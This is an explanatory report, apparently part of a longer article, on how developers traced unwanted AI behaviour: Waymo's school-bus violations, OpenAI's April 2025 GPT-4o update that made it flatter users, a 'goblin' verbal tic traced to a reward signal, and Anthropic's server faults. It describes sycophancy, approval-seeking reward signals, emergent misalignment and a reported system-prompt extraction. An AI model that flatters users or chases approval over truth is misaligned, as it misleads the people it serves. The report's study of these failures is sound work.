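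The lack of a rate per encounter also weakens both sides' claims about how Waymo compares with human drivers. Waymo maintained that its November update had made its cars better than people at handling stopped school buses. The safety engineer Phil Koopman disputed this in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He noted that Austin had about 200 Waymo cars and 24 violations, and estimated that only around 1% of human drivers there had been caught. An Austin school police official had also said that about 98% of the people who received a violation notice in the first semester did not receive a second. But a taxi works for much of the day and may meet far more school buses than a private car, which would make Waymo look worse per car than per encounter. Waymo can calculate the fairer rate per encounter, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked it for the number of encounters.

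The November release combined the new rule of precedence with what Waymo called other enhancements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would not have shown which of these changes was responsible. Waymo reported "successful validation" before it deployed the release but did not describe the tests. Tesla, by comparison, could trigger its braking fault at will in the old software and then show that the same conditions no longer triggered it in the new software.

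### Whether the original explanation holds

The later incidents are consistent with Waymo's account of the August release. That account concerned one way a car could come to pass a school bus, and the January event shows there was at least one other, so Waymo may have found and removed a real cause but left others in place. When the company called its fixes sufficient, it encouraged the stronger belief that this cause explained the whole problem, and the later incidents count against that belief.

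Koopman doubted the account even for the early incidents. He wrote that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, while the recall describes cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then set off again. If he is right about the videos, those cars passed the bus for some other reason, perhaps because the software had not recognised the signals. His evidence does not apply to the cars that did stop. He also objected that a car has no reason to make way for a stationary bus, but Waymo had conceded that the move was inappropriate. Koopman could see what the cars did in the videos but had no access to the calculations behind it. He speculated that Waymo had moved to a system in which a single learned model handles most of the driving, which would make individual mistakes harder to correct.

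The start of the school year weakens the timing evidence for Waymo's account. The company reported that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which reached most cars in mid-September. School buses had returned to the roads only weeks before, after the summer break, so cars would have had more chances to pass one even with unchanged software. Waymo's engineers may have allowed for this by calculating a rate per encounter, but the recall report mentions "increased rates" without stating what they are rates of.

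Waymo could settle most of this from its logs by replaying the recorded sensor data from September through the software from before and after the August release. If only the newer version calculated that the car was in the way and moved it, the explanation would be sound for those events. For each incident after 17 November, Waymo could check whether the software made that calculation again. If it did and the car moved for that reason, the remedy failed. Otherwise, the car passed the bus for a different reason, which might be older than the August release or might have come in with the November one. NHTSA's request for views of the system's perception and planning would cover this evidence, but no such analysis is public.

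## ChatGPT in April 2025: an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. On 2 May OpenAI acknowledged that the new version had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The behaviour was unsanctioned because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

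About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many of them saw the flattery firsthand. But the only account of the training and the decision to launch comes from OpenAI.

### How OpenAI built the update

In the year or so to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. These updates often merged many training changes that had been tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

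During reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, OpenAI uses reward signals to score answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and other such criteria. Each signal has a weight, so adding a new one reduces the others' share of the total. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how this can change what a model learns. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible answer points out the flaw, and another praises the plan. Before the update, only the primary signal counts towards each answer's score. Afterwards, it makes up 70% of the score and the thumbs-up signal makes up 30%.

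| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The primary signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin, but the flattering answer now has the higher total, so training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI explained the update in a similar way, saying it believed that the April changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

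Two changes can also have this effect together even if neither does alone. If the thumbs-up signal counts for only 25%, the candid answer still wins, by 0.70 to 0.675. Suppose another change teaches the model to mention details it remembers about the user, which raises the flattering answer's primary score from 0.60 to 0.65. With this change alone, the candid answer stays well ahead. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by about 0.71 to 0.70, but an engineer who tested each change separately would have missed this and approved both.

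Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since three can be combined in eight ways and ten in 1,024. A developer therefore depends on its tests of the merged model.

### The evidence before the launch

OpenAI did test the merged model, and the results conflicted.

| Evidence | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no release test measured |
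| Safety evaluations | Apparently passed, since they come before the A/B test | Harm to ordinary users, because they dealt mostly with malicious ones |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | The name of the problem: they worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

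The tests had this gap even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. None of that work had yet become part of the release process.

OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it. The test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to earn those ratings should do well on them whether or not its answers have improved. The experts' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on users' approval.

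OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. The software developer Simon Willison, who had found the company's first explanation thin, thought its biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers. The decision is easier to understand without hindsight, because a company that held back every update that somebody found slightly odd would release very little. But a change of personality was not urgent, and OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong and built a test from them.

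### From release to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it prominently, but users noticed and posted many examples on social media. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) described asking for feedback on an outline and reading in the reply that the material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer".

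OpenAI watched users' feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began rolling back the update over 24 hours to keep the service stable.

OpenAI did not give the wording of the prompt in its reports. Goldman reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it from ChatGPT before and after the rollback. The earlier version told the model to "try to match the user's vibe, tone", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If these texts are genuine, the old prompt may also have contributed to the problem.

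### What OpenAI showed and what it inferred

Many users noticed the change within days of the release, which is good evidence that something in it made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The recovery is harder to interpret because OpenAI edited the prompt a day before it began restoring the old model. By Pliny's account, the new wording stayed in place afterwards, so the edit may have caused some of the improvement.

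OpenAI inferred why the update made GPT‑4o flatter its users. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer report on 2 May was more cautious. It said that several changes that had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called all of this an early assessment.

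OpenAI's two accounts also leave unclear how user ratings, the main suspected cause, contributed to the problem. In the first, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. In the second, it described a reward signal based on those ratings as new. Both can be true if earlier versions used the ratings in some other way. In that case, the ratings alone were not enough to cause the problem, which came from the new method or the weight OpenAI gave it.

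Several ablations could have separated the possible causes:

- **The full update without the thumbs-up signal.** If the flattery disappeared, the signal was necessary for it.
- **The previous version plus only the thumbs-up signal.** If the flattery appeared, the signal was sufficient.
- **All eight combinations of the feedback, memory and data changes.** These would show whether the changes had a larger effect together than separately.
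- **The full update with more weight on the primary signal.** This would test whether weakening that signal was what mattered.
- **The finished model with memory on and off, and with each system prompt.** This requires no retraining, so it would have been the cheapest place to start.

Each comparison would also need a reliable measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process lacked in April. Neither of OpenAI's reports gives results from such experiments. OpenAI later traced a different ChatGPT behaviour, the unusually frequent use of certain words for creatures, to a single reward signal.

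### Later research on the suspected causes

Meta ran the experiment closest to the missing ablation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight they gave to a new reward signal, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji. They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

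| Weight on the heart signal | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful as the weight rose. It also learned to say goodbye too early, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the A/B test, the most heavily trained version clearly received the most heart reactions, but its helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model, had fallen the most. OpenAI may have faced a similar conflict in April. Han and colleagues showed that rewarding approval can change a model's personality, but they did not measure whether their models agreed with false claims, so their results do not show that rewarding approval caused GPT-4o's sycophancy.

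Another Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. A reward model trained on these ratings can therefore score flattery as quality. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate answers. The paper likens the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem but does not test OpenAI's model.

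In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. People more often chose the more agreeable answer, but by small margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt, and agreement was often appropriate where the preference for it was strongest. These findings complicate the idea that people simply reward flattery.

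The result depended on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Annotators recruited from five countries for a dataset on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from ordinary users judging their own conversations, so they probably resemble the Chatbot Arena votes more closely. If so, OpenAI's suspicion of user feedback would be reasonable, even though human preferences in general are a weak explanation.

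The same study gives more support to the suspicion about memory. Adding a short user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by seven percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect in real use may differ. In its first account, OpenAI promised more personalisation as a remedy, to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. This might reduce flattery if people can choose a blunter personality, but might increase it if the model gets more information about them.

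A theoretical paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), attributes the problem to people's preferences. If people favour agreeable answers, a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will give those answers higher scores, so predicting thumbs-up ratings more accurately would not help. The paper proposes correcting the reward instead. Its proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

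These studies make it plausible that each of the main causes OpenAI suspected played a part. None of them tested the April update, so they cannot show how much each change contributed to the flattery.

### The promised changes

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those with personality, reliability and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

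OpenAI set no deadlines for most of this and named no outside body to check it. Whether it has kept its most important promise, to block launches, is unconfirmed and especially hard to verify, because a model that a company decides not to release usually leaves no public trace. An outsider would need the internal record of a launch decision, including any objections from testers, to know whether the company now handles such a conflict differently. The adequacy of its testing has since come before the courts.

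### What officials did later

OpenAI probably did not have to tell any authority about the April 2025 update. The US recall rules that applied to Tesla and Waymo cover only vehicles and their equipment, and the EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents had not yet taken effect. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the update mentions notifying an authority.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in the United States, wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies. They demanded that the companies commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures for chatbots, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They also called for outside audits to look for sycophantic and delusional answers, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI, Google Under Fire, US Attorneys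 General Demand Urgent Fix*.

The attorneys general could make these demands without a new AI law because they relied on existing duties to warn users of risks and to avoid marketing defective products, as the law firm Fox Rothschild explains in *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). The attorneys general defined sycophantic output as the result of a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, which is close to OpenAI's explanation of what the thumbs-up signal had encouraged.

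On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) called sycophancy a "design feature" meant to draw users into longer conversations. OpenAI had described it as an unintended side effect. According to its own account of the launch, which falls somewhere between these two descriptions, OpenAI did not set out to build a model that flattered users, but it released one because users liked it. The earlier discussions among its staff could also help a state argue that the harm was foreseeable.

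Some of Florida's evidence is weaker. The complaint cites a newspaper's finding that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but that count does not separate deserved agreement from flattery. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and applies it to the model used by five people in cases of serious harm, although OpenAI was describing only the April update. One of the five, 16-year-old Adam Raine, died by suicide on the day Altman gave a talk, which the complaint cites from a podcast dated 15 April. He therefore died at least nine days before the rollout, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. An earlier version of GPT-4o may also have been sycophantic, but the state would need separate evidence of that.

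Such evidence may come from an investigation that began the same month. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) lists sycophancy among the subpoena's subjects. Training records and testers' notes could show what the public reports leave open, such as how much weight the thumbs-up signal had and what the experts told their managers. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

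Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests ChatGPT, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported.

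OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In the statements quoted in the press, OpenAI mainly discussed the safety of young users and did not respond to the allegation that it had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose.

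## ChatGPT from 2025 to 2026: a verbal habit traced to one reward signal

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, along with gremlins and other creatures, usually in metaphors and in conversations about something else. The habit did no harm, but neither OpenAI nor its customers had asked for it. OpenAI traced it further into training than it had traced GPT-4o's flattery a year earlier, and published the investigation as *Where the goblins came from* on 29 April 2026. Outsiders could confirm the habit, but the account of its cause comes only from OpenAI.

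### Counting two words

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

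OpenAI did not publish the rate per answer, and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. The company was not alarmed at the time. No evaluation score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped, so nothing pointed to a particular change.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the subject, defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. Because a word count alone can mislead, an investigator has to compare the model's text with other writing that has a similar purpose and audience. When OpenAI later searched for more creature words, it classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

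Outside testers got mixed results. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from the week of OpenAI's report, describes a chart from the model-comparison site Arena confirming that the habit had become more common in Arena's own traffic. The post's author then spent about an hour trying to reproduce the habit and mostly failed. In ten short conversations about fantasy with each of five models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each and the three newer models never did. The author wrongly took this as evidence against a cause in training. Ten conversations with a model will usually miss a rare habit, and many of the other test questions asked for a single word, which left no room for a metaphor.

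### From a personality to its reward signal

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, creature words increased again, by more than before. This time the company looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" one added a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

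Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 26.7 times their proportional share. The other 97.5% of answers contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, about 0.34 times their share. The average Nerdy answer therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average other answer.

This narrowed OpenAI's search but didn't identify the cause. The prompt included an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than others. But mentions had also increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training for the personality was amplifying them.

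OpenAI tested this with a reward audit, which examines what kinds of answer a reward signal favours. Using its programming tool Codex, it took answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing answers within a task matters because some tasks earn higher scores whatever the wording. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once because it favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

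OpenAI did not state how many datasets it audited or how large the preference was. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. A signal with no real preference would get 16 or more out of 21 only about once in 75 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though it is more plausible if OpenAI checked dozens of signals.

A more serious doubt is that answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the signal could have rewarded the playfulness rather than the goblins. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the otherwise unchanged answer again would help to separate the two. This counterfactual test needs no retraining, but OpenAI did not report doing it.

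*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates a similar audit. It generated possible explanations for an open reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, filtered them with counterfactual tests and grouped the rest into six suspected biases. These included preferences for padding and prestigious-sounding language. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct one unwanted preference, training may exploit another instead. OpenAI reduced this risk by removing the whole Nerdy signal rather than adding a penalty for goblins.

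### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt, they might triple from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

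Such spread is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. But parallel rises would also be likely if something else in training, such as a different signal, had encouraged the word everywhere. The test is therefore good evidence that the two rises were connected, but weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward caused both.

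OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained creature words, so the model used those words more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A later model could pick up the habit from these examples even without a further reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It did not publish a count, so it is unclear whether there were enough to affect the model.

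The habit may also be older than OpenAI's first measurement. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reported that some users had noticed it for at least a year, or since about April 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that it may have begun before GPT-5.1. If so, the Nerdy reward may have amplified an existing tendency.

### Why the goblins were slow to disappear

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers fell. The drop was predictable because two-thirds of the mentions had come from Nerdy answers, but retiring the personality did not change the model's weights. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out examples with creature words.

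This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI released the model on 23 April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. This is some of the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

Employees noticed the model's mentions of goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo reported that the instruction appeared twice and became public with Codex's code before OpenAI had explained it. GPT-5.5 did not have the instruction when people used it through Arena.

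A written instruction is quick to add, but it may have side effects. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the tester asked GPT-5.5 ten times whether goblins were good or bad. It answered "Bad" every time without the Codex prompt and "Good" every time with it. The goblin instruction may not have caused the change, because the prompt contains much else. Anyone could test this by removing the instruction, since OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without that instruction.

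### What retraining would add

OpenAI's explanation of the habit is better supported than its account of GPT-4o, because this time OpenAI measured what the suspected reward signal favoured. But the habit's concentration in Nerdy answers, the audit and the parallel rises are all correlations. OpenAI did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward but otherwise the same.

Four training runs could separate the reward from the feedback loop:

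| | Answers with creature words reused as training data | Those answers filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | The original method | Tests whether the reward spreads the habit without the loop |
| Nerdy reward removed | Tests whether the old examples are enough to sustain the habit | OpenAI's remedy |

If mentions of goblins became rare in both runs without the reward, the reward was necessary. If they became rare only when OpenAI also filtered the data, the old examples could sustain the habit without the reward. OpenAI made both changes together, so even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked. The runs would be expensive for a harmless habit, although runs on a smaller model might give a useful answer.

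### Comparing two versions of a model

OpenAI's investigation depended on knowing which words to count. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the company noticed the problem only because it involved a single noun. A text search would not find other possible habits, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds. The essay claims that such cases are probably much more common than the known ones, but this is a guess. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for them by studying users' reactions. This method may miss behaviour that users like or do not notice.

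Model diffing looks for differences between two versions of a model without specifying in advance what to look for. The simplest form compares their answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar ones and summarised each group as a hypothesis. A second model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

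The method revealed changes that Google had not documented. By the researchers' count, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. The method failed on a model trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never showed in its answers to the test prompts. It could also miss the goblin habit if the test left out the Nerdy prompt.

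*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to each possible next token, then ranks tokens by how often they show one of the largest changes. This comparison can reveal a change even on unrelated text, because a word can become more likely without appearing in any sampled answer. The method seems well suited to a verbal habit like mentioning goblins, but it requires access to the models' probabilities.

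Other methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and reserved some features for each model alone. One of Qwen's features corresponded to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how Qwen censored sensitive topics.

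In an artificial test where they knew the right answers, their design found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They suggested that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before release, but did not test this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that it can be hard to tell whether a feature in a fine-tuned model came from the fine-tuning. Even a real difference between two versions does not show which reward or data caused it.

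### When narrow training has broad effects

The spread of the goblins resembles a more dangerous effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes how a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow topic becomes malicious on unrelated ones. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) summarises the two-step form of model diffing that OpenAI's researchers used to study this effect. They first picked the features whose activity had changed most after the fine-tuning, then tested which of them affected the behaviour. Several of these features represented malicious personas.

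*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides stronger evidence for this explanation. It identifies a pattern of activations that exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to a model without that fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. By analogy, training for the Nerdy personality might have strengthened a playful persona that the model also used elsewhere, though OpenAI did not report looking for such a persona.

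The explanation remains disputed. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), using a different judge or threshold to score the same answers can substantially change the measured amount of misalignment, and the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Uses of the word "goblin" are easier to measure, because two people counting them will get the same total.

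### Finding the training examples responsible

Data attribution is the attempt to identify the training examples that led to a behaviour. *Where do LLM values come from* notes that Anthropic used it to trace false statements by Claude to datasets containing fictional stories about misaligned AI.

The direct test would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

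influence of *z* on *q* = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the answer under investigation. The gradient *g*(*z*) describes how the model's error on *z* would change if each weight changed slightly, and *g*(*q*) does the same for *q*. The Hessian *H* describes how the gradients change as the weights move. A high score means that the model should be less likely to give the answer *q* without *z* in its training data.

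Large models have far too many weights to compute *H* exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true. It also estimates the effect of removing only one example at a time. If thousands of examples contain "goblin", removing any one may make no difference even though together they cause the habit.

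Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether influence functions find the examples a model learned from. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether three versions of the method gave those sentences high scores. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or construction. In the goblin case, influence functions might give high scores to playful answers that mention no creatures.

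Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used retraining to check influence scores for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed a fifth of the examples, selected in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each selection.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
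|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Barely changed |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores contained useful information, but removing the worst examples helped only a little. Training on just 5% of the data produced roughly the full effect, so many of the examples could substitute for one another. A developer who deletes only the worst examples may therefore leave the behaviour almost intact.

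Filtering worked better on a fault that nobody had planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how an open model, OLMo 2 7B, began to comply with some harmful requests that included harmless formatting instructions after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ranked the training pairs by comparing patterns of activations. Removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%. The method cost less than a tenth as much as the alternatives they tested.

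*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested four families of attribution methods on broad behaviours that a model had acquired in fine-tuning, with less encouraging results. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining often worked no better than removing examples at random. The compliance fault came from a recognisable kind of faulty data, while a broad behaviour may depend on almost everything in the dataset. The goblin habit was probably somewhere in between, since the word is easy to filter but the playful style around it is not.

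Checking an attribution by retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time for it. Methods that need less computation can at least narrow the search. *Concept Influence* (2026) scores examples by their effect on a general concept, such as "evil", rather than on a particular answer. A model trained on examples selected this way from a set of insecure computer code reached about 10% on a measure of evil answers, compared with about 1% for a model trained on the whole set.

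Developers can also inspect the data before training. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* examined a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs and found that training on it would weaken a model's resistance to some harmful requests. The work was possible because Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models, publishes its training data, methods and intermediate model versions. OpenAI does not publish these for ChatGPT, so only OpenAI can run the missing goblin experiments on the affected models.

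## Claude in 2025 and 2026: complaints traced to faults outside the model

Anthropic has twice investigated long runs of complaints that Claude had become worse, and both times concluded that the models had not changed. In August and September 2025 the faults were in the servers that run Claude. In March and April 2026 they were in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Each incident involved three overlapping problems, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. OpenAI had traced ChatGPT's goblins to training, whereas Anthropic had to search everything around the model. The account of the causes comes only from Anthropic, though users documented the symptoms.

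### Three server faults in one month

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it directly or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced three faults into this system.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing, 4 September |
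| A wrong setting produced stray characters | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback, 2 September |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback, 4 September |

The routing fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for a feature that would let Claude take in a million tokens at once. Ordinary requests got worse answers there, and Anthropic did not explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

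That figure understates how many people the fault affected, because about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get a long series of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms. Two customers using the same model could therefore disagree in good faith about whether it had deteriorated.

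The stray foreign characters came from an optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. It also put obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic removed this fault after eight days, while the routing fault lasted a month. Thai script in an English answer is easier to recognise as a malfunction than a slightly worse answer, which could be bad luck.

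Users started to complain in early August. Anthropic took the reports for normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its staff did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change, because it had seemed routine. Comparing complaint dates with release dates usually narrows the search for a cause, but it helped less here because Anthropic had made three relevant changes within five days, on top of the fault from early August.

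### How removing a workaround exposed the compiler fault

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. The fault in Google's compiler for TPUs, called XLA, had been there for some time, and Anthropic exposed it while repairing something else:

1. Before drawing each token at random, the software discards unlikely candidates to keep out nonsense. It typically keeps enough of the most probable ones to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability.
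2. A large model is spread over many TPUs, so the chips have to exchange data to rank the candidates.
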